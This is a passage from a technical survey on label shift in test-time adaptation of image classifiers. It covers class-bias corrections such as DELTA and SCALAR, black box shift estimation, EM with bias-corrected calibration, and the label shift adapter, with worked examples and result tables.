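Zhao, Chen and Xia (2023), in *DELTA*, separate the effect of batch statistics from that of entropy updates by normalizing with running averages instead. On a CIFAR-100-C stream with the classes in order, the frozen model's accuracy was 53.5%, compared with 27.3% for batch-norm adaptation and 23.7% for TENT. With running averages, batch-norm adaptation rose to 63.5% and TENT to 64.1%. Most of the drop in accuracy on this stream therefore came from the batch statistics, and the entropy updates lowered it by at most 3.6 points.

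The updates still left a mark on the predictions. Zhao and colleagues counted how often a network predicted each class on 10,000 noisy CIFAR-100 images in random order, with 100 images per class. They report the difference between the most and least predicted classes:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Difference in number of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 27.0 | 956 |
| New statistics only | 58.0 | 122 |
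| New statistics and entropy updates | 62.2 | 270 |
| The same, with a reweighted loss | 63.9 | 122 |

Class bias can grow while accuracy rises, so it can go unnoticed if only accuracy is measured. Better statistics made the predictions more accurate and more even. Entropy minimization then raised accuracy by another 4.2 points but more than doubled the difference. On the class-ordered stream, it increased the difference from 130 to 469 and raised accuracy by only 0.4 points.

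### Reweighting the loss

The last row of that table uses DELTA's second component, which gives images from frequently predicted classes less influence on the update. It keeps a running frequency $f_k$ of predictions for each class and gives an image with predicted class $k$ the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{f_k + \epsilon}$$

It then rescales the weights so they average one within the batch. If 90% of recent predictions are deer and 10% are foxes, each fox prediction counts nine times as much as a deer prediction, and the two classes have equal total influence.

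Reweighting changes the size of an image's update but not its direction. A fox image that the model labels as a deer still pushes the model towards predicting deer, but less strongly. DELTA also rescales the weights within each batch, so if the model predicts deer for every image in a batch, the images get equal weights and the update is the same as without reweighting.

On the most strongly ordered CIFAR-100-C stream, mean recall was 53.5% for the frozen model, 33.7% for TENT and 67.1% for TENT with both of DELTA's components. On frames from real videos, where classes naturally come in runs, the frozen model scored 74.0%, TENT 51.7% and TENT with DELTA 75.7%. Nearly all of DELTA's 24-point improvement over TENT on the video frames reversed damage from adaptation, and the net gain over the frozen model was 1.7 points.

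Emphasizing confident images strengthens class bias, because those images tend to come from classes the model already favours. Reweighting by class has the opposite effect. Zhao and colleagues tested a version of entropy minimization that discards uncertain images and gives the most confident ones extra weight. It scored 44.3% on randomly ordered ImageNet-C, against 42.7% for TENT, but only 4.1% on the most strongly ordered stream, against 12.1% for TENT.

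Nielen and colleagues propose a similar correction that divides each image's loss by the running frequency of its predicted class, without rescaling within the batch. A long run of deer images therefore shrinks the updates as well as rebalancing them. On randomly ordered ImageNet-C, the correction raised accuracy from the frozen model's 31.4% to 48.8%. It also eliminated the collapses at particular hospitals. When images arrived one class at a time, accuracy was 38.2%. While a single class is arriving, every prediction of another class is an error, and the correction gives those errors the most weight. A slower running average, which smooths over many classes, recovered most of the lost accuracy, reaching 46.8%.

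### Balancing the predictions over a window

Amar and Lindenbaum act on the pseudo-labels themselves. They first track a warning sign that needs no true labels, the effective number of classes in the model's recent predictions:

$$C_{\text{eff}} = \exp\!\Big(-\sum_y \bar p(y)\log \bar p(y)\Big)$$

where $\bar p(y)$ is the average probability of class $y$ over a window of recent images. It equals 1,000 if the model uses 1,000 classes equally and 1 if it predicts a single class with certainty. In their ImageNet-C streams, error tended to rise as this number fell.

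A low effective number of classes can reflect the true class mix rather than a fault. On the head-tail stream, where 50 classes supply 84% of the images, the true class shares have an effective number of about 124. A camera trap that photographs only deer and foxes should have a value of 2 or less. An unexplained decline is the warning sign, but it is hard to recognise without some idea of the true mix.

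Their method, SCALAR, keeps the predictions for the last 1,024 images and adjusts them until the class totals match a chosen target, by default equal shares. The adjustment uses the Sinkhorn algorithm, which alternates between two steps: scale each class's probabilities to give the right total, then rescale each image's probabilities to add up to one. Four images and two classes are enough to show one round, with a target of two images per class:

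| Image | Original deer / fox | After scaling the classes | After rescaling the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.60 / 0.20 | 0.75 / 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.53 / 0.40 | 0.57 / 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.60 | 0.44 / 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.80 | 0.33 / 0.67 |
| Total | 3.0 / 1.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.09 / 1.91 |

SCALAR does five such rounds. The images with the weakest evidence for deer get "fox" as their training target. If all four images are deer, two of these targets are wrong. Unlike reweighting, relabeling can reverse the direction of an update.

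The main tests use a vision transformer with a teacher and a student. The student learns to match the teacher's predictions, and the teacher's parameters are a moving average of the student's. SCALAR mixes the balanced targets equally with the original loss. Amar and Lindenbaum varied the speed of adaptation on the head-tail stream, where each corruption has new dominant classes. The table gives the error, in per cent, on the corrupted stream and on clean images afterwards.

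| Speed | No balancing | Balanced to equal shares | Balanced to true shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 86.8 / 76.4 | 48.1 / 21.1 | 46.1 / 22.2 |
| Medium | 48.3 / 25.2 | 42.9 / 18.2 | 42.5 / 17.7 |
| Low | 47.5 / 17.4 | 49.1 / 17.3 | 48.2 / 17.1 |

At high learning speed, two of the three runs without balancing collapsed. Balancing prevented this even with the wrong target, but merely making the targets more confident did not. At low speed there was little drift to prevent. Balancing towards equal class shares raised the error by 1.6 points, and balancing towards the true shares gave no improvement. Medium speed with balancing gave the lowest errors, so balancing may be useful in practice because it allows faster learning.

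Equal shares are a worse target when some classes are missing from the stream. Amar and Lindenbaum made five passes over a stream with only 50 of the 1,000 classes. At a low learning rate, the error of EATA alone fell from 51.2% in the first pass to 44.2% in the fifth. With balancing to equal shares it fell only to 48.7%, and with balancing to the true shares it fell to 42.6%. At six times that learning rate, the error of EATA alone rose from 70.7% to 76.9%. Balancing to equal shares held it near 50%, and balancing to the true shares reduced it to 37.3%. A rough target therefore seems to be enough for stability, though the full gain seems to require an accurate one. Each setting had only two runs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

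Some of the largest improvements come from extreme settings. On the balanced ImageNet-C stream with a ResNet-50, SCALAR cut TENT's error from 95.9% to 69.8% when the learning rate was 600 times the best one for TENT. At the best rate, it cut the error by only one percentage point, from 67.5% to 66.5%.

### CLIP on class-ordered streams

Many methods for adapting CLIP leave its weights unchanged. Some store features from earlier images, and others adjust only the vectors that represent the classes. Huang and colleagues tested such methods on Dirichlet-ordered streams and on streams where the classes arrive separately. Most performed close to unadapted CLIP and got slightly worse as the ordering became stronger, but none collapsed as severely as older methods often do.

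Huang and colleagues think CLIP's broad knowledge of images and text protects it, but another of their experiments suggests that this protection has limits. Test-time prompt tuning adjusts a few learned vectors in the text input to minimize entropy, and normally resets them after each image. Without resets, accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 images and ended near 3%. Frozen weights and frequent resets, which keep errors from accumulating, probably explain much of CLIP's stability.

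Because these methods are stable, they also gain nothing from the class order, even though after a run of deer the next picture is more likely to show a deer. StatA and MOON, two methods that label whole batches jointly, use this information. When the classes arrived separately, StatA reached 53.5% accuracy and MOON reached 71.0%, and both improved as the label shift became stronger.

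## Estimating the test class frequencies without labels

Both the prior-correction formula and the balancing methods in the previous section work best with the true class shares of the test data. Several methods estimate these shares from unlabelled test images, using the classifier and some labelled images from the same source as the training data.

### Why counting predictions gives a biased estimate

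The obvious method is to run the classifier on the test images and count its predictions. Suppose a classifier has 90% recall for both deer and foxes, and the test set contains 20 images of deer and 80 of foxes. It labels 18 of the deer correctly and mistakes 8 of the foxes for deer, so it counts 26 deer. With 80 deer and 20 foxes, it would count 74 deer. When the recalls are equal, counting moves the estimate towards an even split, because more images from the larger class are misclassified.

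Unequal recalls can make the bias much worse. In the one-dimensional example, the classifier trained with 10% of class +1 correctly labels only 46% of that class. If class +1 makes up 90% of the test data, the classifier predicts it for 42% of the data. Averaging the output probabilities instead of counting predicted labels gives about 43%, because each probability still includes the training prior.

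### Black box shift estimation

If the classifier's mistakes are known, the count can be corrected for them. Let $c_{ji}$ be the entry of the confusion matrix for true class $j$ and predicted class $i$. Under label shift these entries stay the same, so the predicted shares in the test data are

$$p_t(\hat y = i) = \sum_j c_{ji}\, p_t(y=j)$$

Black box shift estimation, the method of Lipton and colleagues, solves these equations in three steps:

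1. Run the classifier on labelled source images that it did not train on, and record the confusion matrix.
2. Run the same classifier on the unlabelled test images, and record the share of each predicted class.
3. Solve the linear system for the true shares.

With two classes, recalls $r_1$ and $r_2$, and a predicted share $q$ for class 1, the solution is

$$\hat p_t(1) = \frac{q-(1-r_2)}{r_1+r_2-1}$$

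For the 26 deer, this gives (0.26 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.20, the true share. In the one-dimensional example, it recovers 90% from 42%. Lipton and colleagues solve for the ratios $w_y = p_t(y)/p_s(y)$, which the prior-correction formula uses.

The method requires that each class look the same in both datasets, that every test class occur in the source data, and that the confusion matrix be invertible. An engineer can check invertibility before deployment. With two classes, the matrix is not invertible only when the recalls add up to exactly one, as they do for a classifier that ignores the image.

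The classifier doesn't have to be accurate, but a poor one makes the estimate noisy. With 1,000 test images and 20% deer, the random error in the predicted share gives a 95% margin of about 3 points when both recalls are 90%. With recalls of 60% and 55%, the formula divides by 0.15 instead of 0.80, and the margin grows to about 21 points. Lipton and colleagues prove a general version for $K$ classes, $n$ labelled source images and $m$ unlabelled test images. With high probability,

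$$\|\hat w-w\|^2 \le \frac{C}{\sigma_{\min}^2}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2\log n}{n}+\frac{K\log m}{m}\right)$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of joint frequencies $p_s(\hat y, y)$. This value is zero if the classifier can't tell some classes apart. Even for a perfect classifier it is only the source share of the rarest class, or 0.02 for fifty equally common species. The term $\|w\|^2$ grows with the shift, so large shifts need more labelled source images. Lipton and colleagues therefore recommend a balanced training set to anyone who can choose one.

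Random error can also produce impossible estimates. If the classifier labels 6% of the pictures as deer, the two-class formula estimates their share as −5%. Lipton and colleagues set negative ratios to zero. This is risky if the ratios are then used in the prior-correction formula, because a class with an estimated share of zero can never be predicted. If the matrix is nearly singular, they skip the correction. Other options are to merge classes that the classifier confuses, or to average its probabilities in steps 1 and 2 instead of counting labels. A later variant, RLLS, adds a penalty that pulls the ratios towards one.

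### A test for whether anything has shifted

Under the same three conditions, the predicted shares change if and only if the true shares do. Lipton and colleagues therefore test for label shift by applying a standard two-sample test to the classifier's predictions on source and test images. In an experiment on handwritten digits, they removed half of the 5s from the training and validation data. Their test detected the change more often than a test that compared the images directly, and it improved as they trained the classifier for longer.

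A positive test result shows that the images have changed, but not that label shift is the cause, because blur can change the predicted class shares just as an increase in foxes can. Lipton and colleagues present this as a benefit, since the test can also detect other kinds of shift. But it means that a positive result alone doesn't justify correcting for new class shares.

They also suggest checking the label-shift assumption. After estimating the ratios, one reweights the source images by class and compares their features with those of the test images. Under label shift, the two sets of features should match up to random error. This comparison uses information that the linear system ignores. The system has as many equations as unknowns, so it returns an answer for almost any set of predicted shares, and only a negative share would suggest a problem.

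### Expectation-maximization

A count treats a picture with a deer probability of 0.51 like one with 0.99. The procedure of Saerens and colleagues uses the probabilities themselves. It is a case of expectation-maximization (EM), a general method for fitting a model when some of the data, here the labels, are missing. Starting from the training shares, it alternates between two updates. The expectation step corrects every image's probabilities for the current estimate of the shares:

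$$p^{(s)}(y|x_k)=\frac{\dfrac{p^{(s)}(y)}{p_s(y)}\,p_s(y|x_k)}{\sum_j \dfrac{p^{(s)}(j)}{p_s(j)}\,p_s(j|x_k)}$$

The maximization step averages the corrected probabilities over the $N$ test images to get a new estimate:

$$p^{(s+1)}(y)=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}p^{(s)}(y|x_k)$$

This example uses four pictures and a classifier trained on equal numbers of deer and foxes. In the first pass, the estimated shares equal the training shares, so the expectation step changes nothing, and the average output gives a new estimate of 60% deer. In the second pass, the ratios of estimated to training shares are 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for deer and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for fox. The classifier gave the first picture a deer probability of 0.9, which is corrected to 1.2 × 0.9 / (1.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.93.

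| Picture | Deer probability from the classifier | After the second expectation step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.66 |

The new estimate is 66% deer. Further passes raise it to 69% and eventually to about 72%, where it stops changing.

Each pass raises the likelihood of the test images, or equivalently

$$\sum_k \log \sum_y \frac{p_s(y|x_k)}{p_s(y)}\,p_t(y)$$

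Saerens and colleagues warned that the procedure might stop at a local maximum that is not the global one. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020) ruled this out in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*. The expression the procedure maximizes is a sum of logarithms of linear functions of the class shares, so it is concave and every local maximum is a global one.

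On the artificial two-class data described earlier, Saerens and colleagues compared EM with the confusion-matrix method, which was already standard in statistics. When the true share was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% and the confusion-matrix method 18.1%. When it was 90%, the estimates were 85.6% and 80.9%. But they measured the confusion matrix on the training images, where a network usually makes fewer errors than on new ones. The accuracies they report imply that counting predicted labels would have given about 18% and 80%, so the matrix corrected almost nothing. Measuring it on held-out images might have brought its estimates much closer to EM's.

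Cutting the training set from 1,000 examples to 100 raised the EM estimate of a class's share from 22.0% to 24.9%, against a true share of 20%. Cutting the test set had little effect, but these figures are averages over ten runs, which hide the larger random error of a single small test set.

Saerens and colleagues also give a test for whether the class shares have changed. If they have not, twice the gain in log-likelihood from replacing the training shares with the estimated ones approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. At a threshold of 0.01, the test detected every shift in all ten runs and raised no false alarms. Like the test on predicted labels, it assumes that each class looks the same as in training.

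### Why calibration needs a bias term for each class

EM relies on calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 80% of images with a deer probability of 0.8 are deer. Suppose the classifier with 90% recall for both classes gives every prediction the same confidence. If that confidence is 0.9, EM corrects the 26% of deer predictions to the true 20%. At 0.99, it gives 25.5%, because such high confidence implies few errors to correct. At 0.8, it overcorrects and gives 10%.

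Neural networks are often overconfident. The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number $T$ chosen to minimize the cross-entropy loss on held-out source images. Alexandari and colleagues found that this leaves some classes with probabilities that are too high on average and others with probabilities that are too low. Their bias-corrected version adds a constant for each class:

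$$p(y=i|x)=\frac{e^{z_i/T+b_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T+b_j}}$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to $b_i$ is the average predicted probability of class $i$ minus its share of the held-out images, so fitting $b_i$ makes the two equal. Vector scaling, an older method, also has these constants but multiplies each logit by its own factor instead of $1/T$.

Alexandari and colleagues tested the estimators on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease. For the CIFAR sets, they drew very uneven test class shares from a Dirichlet distribution with $\alpha=0.1$. For the retinal photographs, they raised the share of healthy eyes from 73% to 90%. The table gives the median squared error of the estimated ratios $w_y$, in thousandths. "Matrix" in the table refers to black box shift estimation with averaged probabilities.

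| Calibration | CIFAR-10: EM | Matrix | CIFAR-100: EM | Matrix | Retina: EM | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.95 | 0.92 | 1,716 | 443 | 56.7 | 25.6 |
| Temperature scaling | 6.93 | 0.91 | 305 | 330 | 52.7 | 21.7 |
| Temperature and class biases | 0.22 | 1.04 | 116 | 304 | 10.4 | 14.2 |
| Vector scaling | 0.20 | 1.03 | 86 | 302 | 9.5 | 15.4 |

Without class biases, EM is less accurate than the confusion matrix in every case but one. Adding them makes EM the more accurate method on all three datasets, by a factor of about five on CIFAR-10. This advantage depends on the size of the shift, and for mild shifts on CIFAR-100 with 10,000 held-out images, RLLS was slightly better.

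Expected calibration error, the usual calibration score, is a poor guide for choosing a calibration method because it uses only the confidence of the top prediction. On CIFAR-100, vector scaling without class biases had a better score than temperature scaling with them, but it estimated the test class frequencies less accurately.

Calibrating without class biases can also cause large errors if the training shares in the denominator of the EM formula come from the labels. If 2% of the source images belong to a class but the network gives it an average probability of 4%, EM will estimate a label shift even on data from the same source. Alexandari and colleagues prove that EM estimates no shift on unshifted data only if the denominator contains the network's average prediction. On the retinal data at 90% healthy, EM after temperature scaling lowered accuracy by 91.8 points with shares taken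 from the labels and raised it by 2.1 points with shares taken from the average prediction. Calibrating with class biases made the two sets of shares agree, and accuracy rose by 3.7 points with either.

Even a well-calibrated estimator needs enough labelled images to beat counting when the shift is small. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, included plain counting in tests on CIFAR-10. These are the mean squared errors of the ratios, in thousandths, with class biases in the calibration for EM:

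| Labelled held-out images | Large shift (α = 0.1): counting | EM | Small shift (α = 10): counting | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 53.2 | 4.97 | 1.41 | 3.94 |
| 4,000 | 49.6 | 2.81 | 1.29 | 0.81 |

Counting is about eleven times worse for the large shift with 1,000 labelled images, but for the small shift its bias causes less error than the noise that calibration and EM add.

### How the two families are related

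Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, show that both estimators do the same thing with different amounts of information. Each replaces an image by a summary $z$ and looks for ratios that satisfy

$$p_t(z)=\sum_y p_s(z,y)\,w_y$$

In the confusion-matrix method, $z$ is the predicted class. In EM it is the whole vector of calibrated probabilities.

The confusion matrix is a crude form of calibration. If 90% of the source images that the network labels as deer show deer, the matrix in effect assigns a deer probability of 0.9 to every image with that label, whether the network's own output was 0.51 or 0.99. These probabilities are correct on average, so the method works even with an uncalibrated network, but they don't distinguish clear images from ambiguous ones.

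Garg and colleagues tested whether this loss explains the difference in accuracy by giving the coarse probabilities to the maximum-likelihood method. It then did about as well as black box shift estimation on artificial data, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. With finer probabilities, its squared error was 2 to 10 times lower. The method's advantage therefore comes from the detail in the probabilities, not from maximizing the likelihood.

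Garg and colleagues also prove that EM approaches the true ratios as the test set grows, provided the probabilities are calibrated and the matrix method's invertibility condition holds. If the probabilities are miscalibrated, the error has two parts. One shrinks with the square root of the number of test images, and the other depends on the miscalibration and remains even with more images. Garg and colleagues, like Alexandari and colleagues, fit the calibration on images that look like the test images, but corrupted test images no longer match the calibration images.

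### How corruption breaks the estimate

Take a classifier with 90% recall for both classes on clean images. Corruption leaves the recall of class 1 at 90% but cuts that of class 2 to 60%. If the true test mix is 50/50, the classifier predicts class 1 for 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65% of the images. The clean confusion matrix turns this into

$$\frac{0.65-0.10}{0.80}\approx 0.69$$

The estimate is 19 points too high, and the class shares haven't changed at all. More test images would only make the wrong answer more precise. The table shows the same calculation for other mixes:

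| True share of class 1 | Predicted share | Estimate with the clean matrix | Estimate with the corrupted matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 50% | 65% | 69% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 88% | 80% |

The clean matrix does not improve on plain counting in any of these rows. In the first row, if the source data were balanced, the predicted shares are the same as before, so the test for label shift does not detect that class 1 has fallen from 50% to 20%.

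EM would not help here. If the network gives each prediction a confidence of 0.9, which matches its accuracy on clean images, EM solves the same equation and also gives 69%. Using this estimate in the prior-correction formula would add about 0.8 to the log-odds of class 1, which the classifier already predicts too often.

Reproducing the corruption on the labelled source images gives the right confusion matrix, and the last column shows the benefit. Unlabelled images alone can't show which matrix is right, but approximate estimates can still be useful, as they were in the RLSbench tests under large shifts in class shares.

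### Batch-norm adaptation and prediction deviation

Batch-norm adaptation may reduce the effect of corruption on recall, but it violates another assumption of black box shift estimation, that the classifier is fixed. An adapted classifier changes with the class mix of each batch. In the one-dimensional example with a 90/10 mix, subtracting the batch mean cuts the recall of the common class from 84% to 58%, and the classifier predicts that class for only 52% of the batch. Correcting this figure with a confusion matrix measured on balanced batches gives an estimated class frequency of 54%, far below the true 90%, even on clean data.

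Jang and Chung found a related problem on CIFAR-10-C with Gaussian noise. They averaged the adapted network's probabilities over each batch and measured how far the average was from equal shares. As the imbalance ratio rose from 1 to 20, the average moved away from equal shares, as it should. At ratios of 50 and above, it moved back toward them, although accuracy kept falling. When one class fills most of the batch, subtracting the batch statistics removes most of the evidence for that class, so the predictions lose confidence and their average looks like that of a balanced batch.

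To tell the two cases apart, they add a measure of confidence, the prediction deviation. For a batch $B$ it is the average cross-entropy between equal shares and each image's predicted probabilities $p_i(x)$:

$$d_B=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\left(-\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log p_i(x)\right)$$

Suppose a classifier makes confident predictions on a balanced batch, giving 0.9 to deer on half the images and 0.9 to fox on the other half. On a batch of only deer, it gives each class 0.5 on every image. The average prediction is 50/50 for both batches, but the deviation is 1.20 for the first and 0.69 for the second, the lowest possible value with two classes. In Jang and Chung's tests, the deviation fell along with accuracy as the imbalance grew.

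Adding the deviation to the input of the correction module, which adjusts predictions batch by batch, raised accuracy on long-tailed CIFAR-10-C by 3.4 points at $\rho=1$, 6.7 at $\rho=10$ and 3.2 at $\rho=100$. With only the average prediction as input, the module lowered accuracy on balanced data from 85.2% to 81.8%, presumably because it could not distinguish a balanced batch from a severely imbalanced one.

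The deviation measures how severe the shift is, but it doesn't show which classes have become common. It can also fall because heavy noise makes predictions less confident, even when the classes are balanced, so a threshold set on clean images could flag severe corruption as label shift.

### Streams whose class frequencies change

A camera trap needs a new estimate whenever its mix of animals changes. Lipton and colleagues note that applying their method to a longer window of recent images reduces random error but includes more outdated images. With two equally common classes and 90% recall for both, 100 images give a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and 2,500 images give about 2.5. A camera that takes 100 pictures a day needs 25 days to collect 2,500, and the mix may change a lot in that time. Running averages of a model's own predictions, like the one DELTA uses to weight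 its loss, involve the same trade-off and also have the bias of plain counting.

Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, update the estimate after every image. Their method starts from EM with a Dirichlet prior on the class shares, which changes the maximization step to

$$p^{(s+1)}(y)\propto \alpha_y-1+\sum_k p^{(s)}(y|x_k)$$

The term $\alpha_y-1$ acts as a count of imaginary images of class $y$. An earlier method used the same $\alpha$ for every class, which pulls the estimate towards equal class frequencies. Hu and Barria make $\alpha_y$ proportional to the current estimate, scaled so that its value for the most common class is a large constant $c$. In the online version, the imaginary images represent the images seen earlier, and a term for the newest image replaces the sum over the whole test set. A larger $c$ makes each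 step smaller, so the estimate is more precise but adjusts more slowly.

They tested it on classifiers trained on long-tailed CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with clean test images. The table shows ImageNet results for a long-tailed test mix with the classes in random order and an imbalance ratio of 50. The KL divergence measures how far the estimated class shares are from the true ones and is zero for a perfect estimate.

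| Method | KL divergence | Accuracy after correction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EM | 1.584 | 46.0 |
| Black box shift estimation | 0.351 | 50.9 |
| Dynamic Dirichlet prior, whole test set | 0.180 | 52.8 |
| Dynamic Dirichlet prior, online | 0.224 | 52.2 |

The online version loses little by processing each image only once. EM does very badly here, and poor calibration may be part of the reason, since the comparison appears to use the original procedure of Saerens and colleagues. A better estimate doesn't always improve predictions. On CIFAR-100 with milder training imbalance, the dynamic prior had about half EM's divergence (0.053 against 0.109) but slightly lower accuracy (68.3% against 68.5%).

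Each of these streams had a fixed class mix, so the experiments show how fast the estimate settles but not how well it follows a change. It settled after about 1,500 to 2,000 images on CIFAR-100 and 10,000 or more on ImageNet. A camera whose class mix changes every few hundred images would need a setting that updates the estimate faster, which would make it less precise.

The incremental prior update of Zhang and colleagues needs the whole test set at the start, unlike methods for streams. It sorts the images by confidence and counts the predicted classes among the most confident ones. The fraction it counts equals the lowest recall of any class on held-out data, so if that recall is 80%, it starts with the top 80%. It then goes through the rest in order of falling confidence. For each image, it corrects the probabilities with the current class shares, takes the top class and adds it to the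 count. Finally, it corrects the probabilities for all the images with the resulting shares.

On clean CIFAR-10 images, with 2,500 labelled held-out images and class biases in the calibration, this method reduced the squared error from EM's 3.16 thousandths to 2.07 for large shifts, and from 1.15 to 0.33 for small ones. Zhang and colleagues tested it only on clean CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, and leave streams to future work. Corruption could be a particular problem because the method assumes that the most confident predictions are almost all correct. On the foggy ImageNet-C images described earlier, an unadapted network labelled a quarter of the pictures as geysers. If many of those labels were confident, the count would start with far too many geysers, and each later correction would favour geysers further.

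## Correcting predictions when both shifts are present

The prior-correction formula can't fully correct the predictions of a model that has recomputed its batch-norm statistics, even when the exact class shares of the test data are known. The formula assumes that each class produces the same features as in training, but recomputing the statistics on an imbalanced batch changes those features.

### Why a prior ratio is not enough

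In the one-dimensional example with a 90/10 mix, subtracting the batch mean moves the boundary from 0 to 0.8 and cuts accuracy to 61.8%. Applying the formula with the true class shares adds 2.2 to the log-odds of the common class. This moves the boundary to −0.30 and raises accuracy to 88.9%, compared with 93.0% at the best boundary. The gap remains because subtracting the mean lowered the log-odds by 1.6, and the formula doesn't correct for that.

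With more classes, the missing amounts depend on how similar the classes are. Take the four-class model of Jang and Chung, with the same spacing as before and class 1 at 40%. If the logit of a class is the product of the point and the class mean, divided by $\sigma^2$, then subtracting the batch mean changes each logit by a fixed amount:

| Class | Test share | Needed to restore the logit | Added by the prior ratio |
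|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | +6.1 | +0.47 |
| 2 | 25% | +2.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 25% | −2.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 10% | −6.1 | −0.92 |

Classes 2 and 3 have the same share as in training, so their prior ratio is 1 and neither is corrected. But they need opposite corrections, because class 2 resembles the class that has become common more than class 3 does. A correction therefore has to account for which classes resemble each other.

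Jang and Chung derive a more general version. They look for the matrix that best restores the logits after the batch mean changes, and find that it depends on the training shares, the test shares and the inner products between the class means. Their derivation mistakenly inverts a matrix that is always singular because the class shares add up to one, but a pseudo-inverse would work instead.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *ODS*, separate the two problems in a bound. Let $\varepsilon_s$ be the error on training data, $\varepsilon_t$ the error on test data after prior correction, and $\hat\pi$ the estimated test shares. Then

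$$|\varepsilon_s-\varepsilon_t| \le C\left\|1-\frac{p_t(y)}{\hat\pi(y)}\right\|_1 B + 2(K-1)\,\Delta$$

where $C$ is a constant, $B$ is the highest error rate of any class in training, and $\Delta$ is the largest change in any off-diagonal entry of the confusion matrix. Exact shares make the first term zero but leave the second as it was. The bound is very loose: with ten classes, a change of 6 points in one entry already puts the second term above 100%.

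A method called ROID shows how badly a prior correction can fail in practice. As the survey *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) describes, it takes the average prediction $\hat p$ of each batch as an estimate of the class shares and smooths it towards equal shares:

$$\bar p = \frac{\hat p+\gamma}{1+\gamma K}$$

with $\gamma$ setting the strength. On CIFAR-10-C with all corruptions mixed, Jang and Chung measured 80.3% for ROID on a shuffled stream and 12.9% on a Dirichlet-ordered one, against 71.7% for the frozen model on both. ROID also updates the network's weights, so the prior correction isn't solely to blame, but it clearly didn't rescue the predictions.

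### The label shift adapter

Park and colleagues train a small extra network, the label shift adapter, which changes the end of the classifier to suit the class mix. For the final feature vector $h$ and the classifier's weights $W$ and $b$, the new logits are

$$z = (\gamma_h h+\beta_h)(W+\Delta W)+(b+\Delta b)$$

The adapter outputs $\gamma_h$, $\beta_h$, $\Delta W$ and $\Delta b$. It adds about 1% to a ResNet-18's parameter count and almost nothing to its computation.

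Park and colleagues train the adapter on the labelled source images while the original network stays frozen. At each step they give it one of three class mixes and use the adjusted loss from long-tailed training, with a strength $\tau$ that matches the mix:

| Class mix given to the adapter | τ | Classes that the resulting scores favour |
|---|---|---|
| Training shares | 0 | Common in training |
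| Equal shares | 1 | None |
| Training shares in reverse order | 2 | Rare in training |

The last row works because the loss adds $2\log p_s(y)$ to the scores when $\log p_s(y)$ would be enough, so the network learns scores that include $-\log p_s(y)$ to compensate. If the training frequencies fall exponentially from class to class, this term equals the log of the reversed frequencies plus a constant, which is the correct prior for a reversed test set.

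The adapter receives the list of class shares reduced to one number, a weighted sum whose weights follow the order of class frequency in training. Park and colleagues found training more stable with this number than with the whole list. The reduction discards much of the information in the list, so the adapter makes the same adjustment for some very different streams. With weights of 1 to 10, for example, the sum is 5.5 both when all ten classes have equal shares and when the stream is split evenly between the fifth and sixth classes.

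In deployment, the estimate of the shares starts out equal and follows the average prediction $\bar p_t$ of each batch:

$$\hat\pi_t=\alpha\,\bar p_t+(1-\alpha)\,\hat\pi_{t-1}$$

TENT or another method then uses the adjusted classifier's predictions to update the normalization parameters. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10-C for a model trained on a long-tailed set. "Instance-aware" refers to the normalization layers from NOTE, which don't use batch statistics.

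| | Forward 50 | Uniform | Reversed 50 | Average of seven mixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 56.8 | 44.7 | 33.9 | 45.1 |
| TENT | 80.4 | 43.7 | 20.3 | 49.2 |
| TENT with adapter | 80.4 | 53.9 | 30.3 | 55.2 |
| Instance-aware | 76.2 | 62.2 | 49.7 | 62.8 |
| Instance-aware with logit adjustment | 78.9 | 58.9 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| Instance-aware with adapter | 80.6 | 63.3 | 71.6 | 72.6 |
| Instance-aware with adapter and true shares | 81.6 | 69.6 | 72.9 | 73.9 |

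The adapter recovers ten points on the reversed set when combined with TENT, but still scores below the frozen model. It gains 22 points on the same set when used with layers that avoid batch statistics, so it seems to work best when something else has already dealt with the normalization error.

Plain logit adjustment with estimated class shares lowers the average by 3.3 points. It gains on the forward set but loses ten points on the reversed one, as one would expect if the estimates lean towards the classes that were common in training. We can't tell from this comparison how logit adjustment would do with the true shares. On CIFAR-100-C it made almost no difference (32.2% against 32.4% without it), while the adapter reached 38.0%.

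Giving the adapter the true shares adds only 1.3 points on average, and most of that comes from the uniform set. On the other six mixes, they add at most 1.2 points. The gap is also small on CIFAR-100-C (38.0% against 39.0%) and ImageNet-C (38.5% against 38.8%). I wouldn't read this as proof that the estimates are accurate, because the adapter uses only one number from them.

The adapter also helps on images without artificial corruption. In the earlier test of moving from rendered 3D objects to real photographs, it raised TENT's accuracy from 48.7% to 73.0%, above the frozen model's 51.5%. On DomainNet, where class shares differ naturally between photographs, paintings and sketches, the gain was smaller, from 70.3% to 71.6%.

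### DART: learning the errors of batch-norm adaptation

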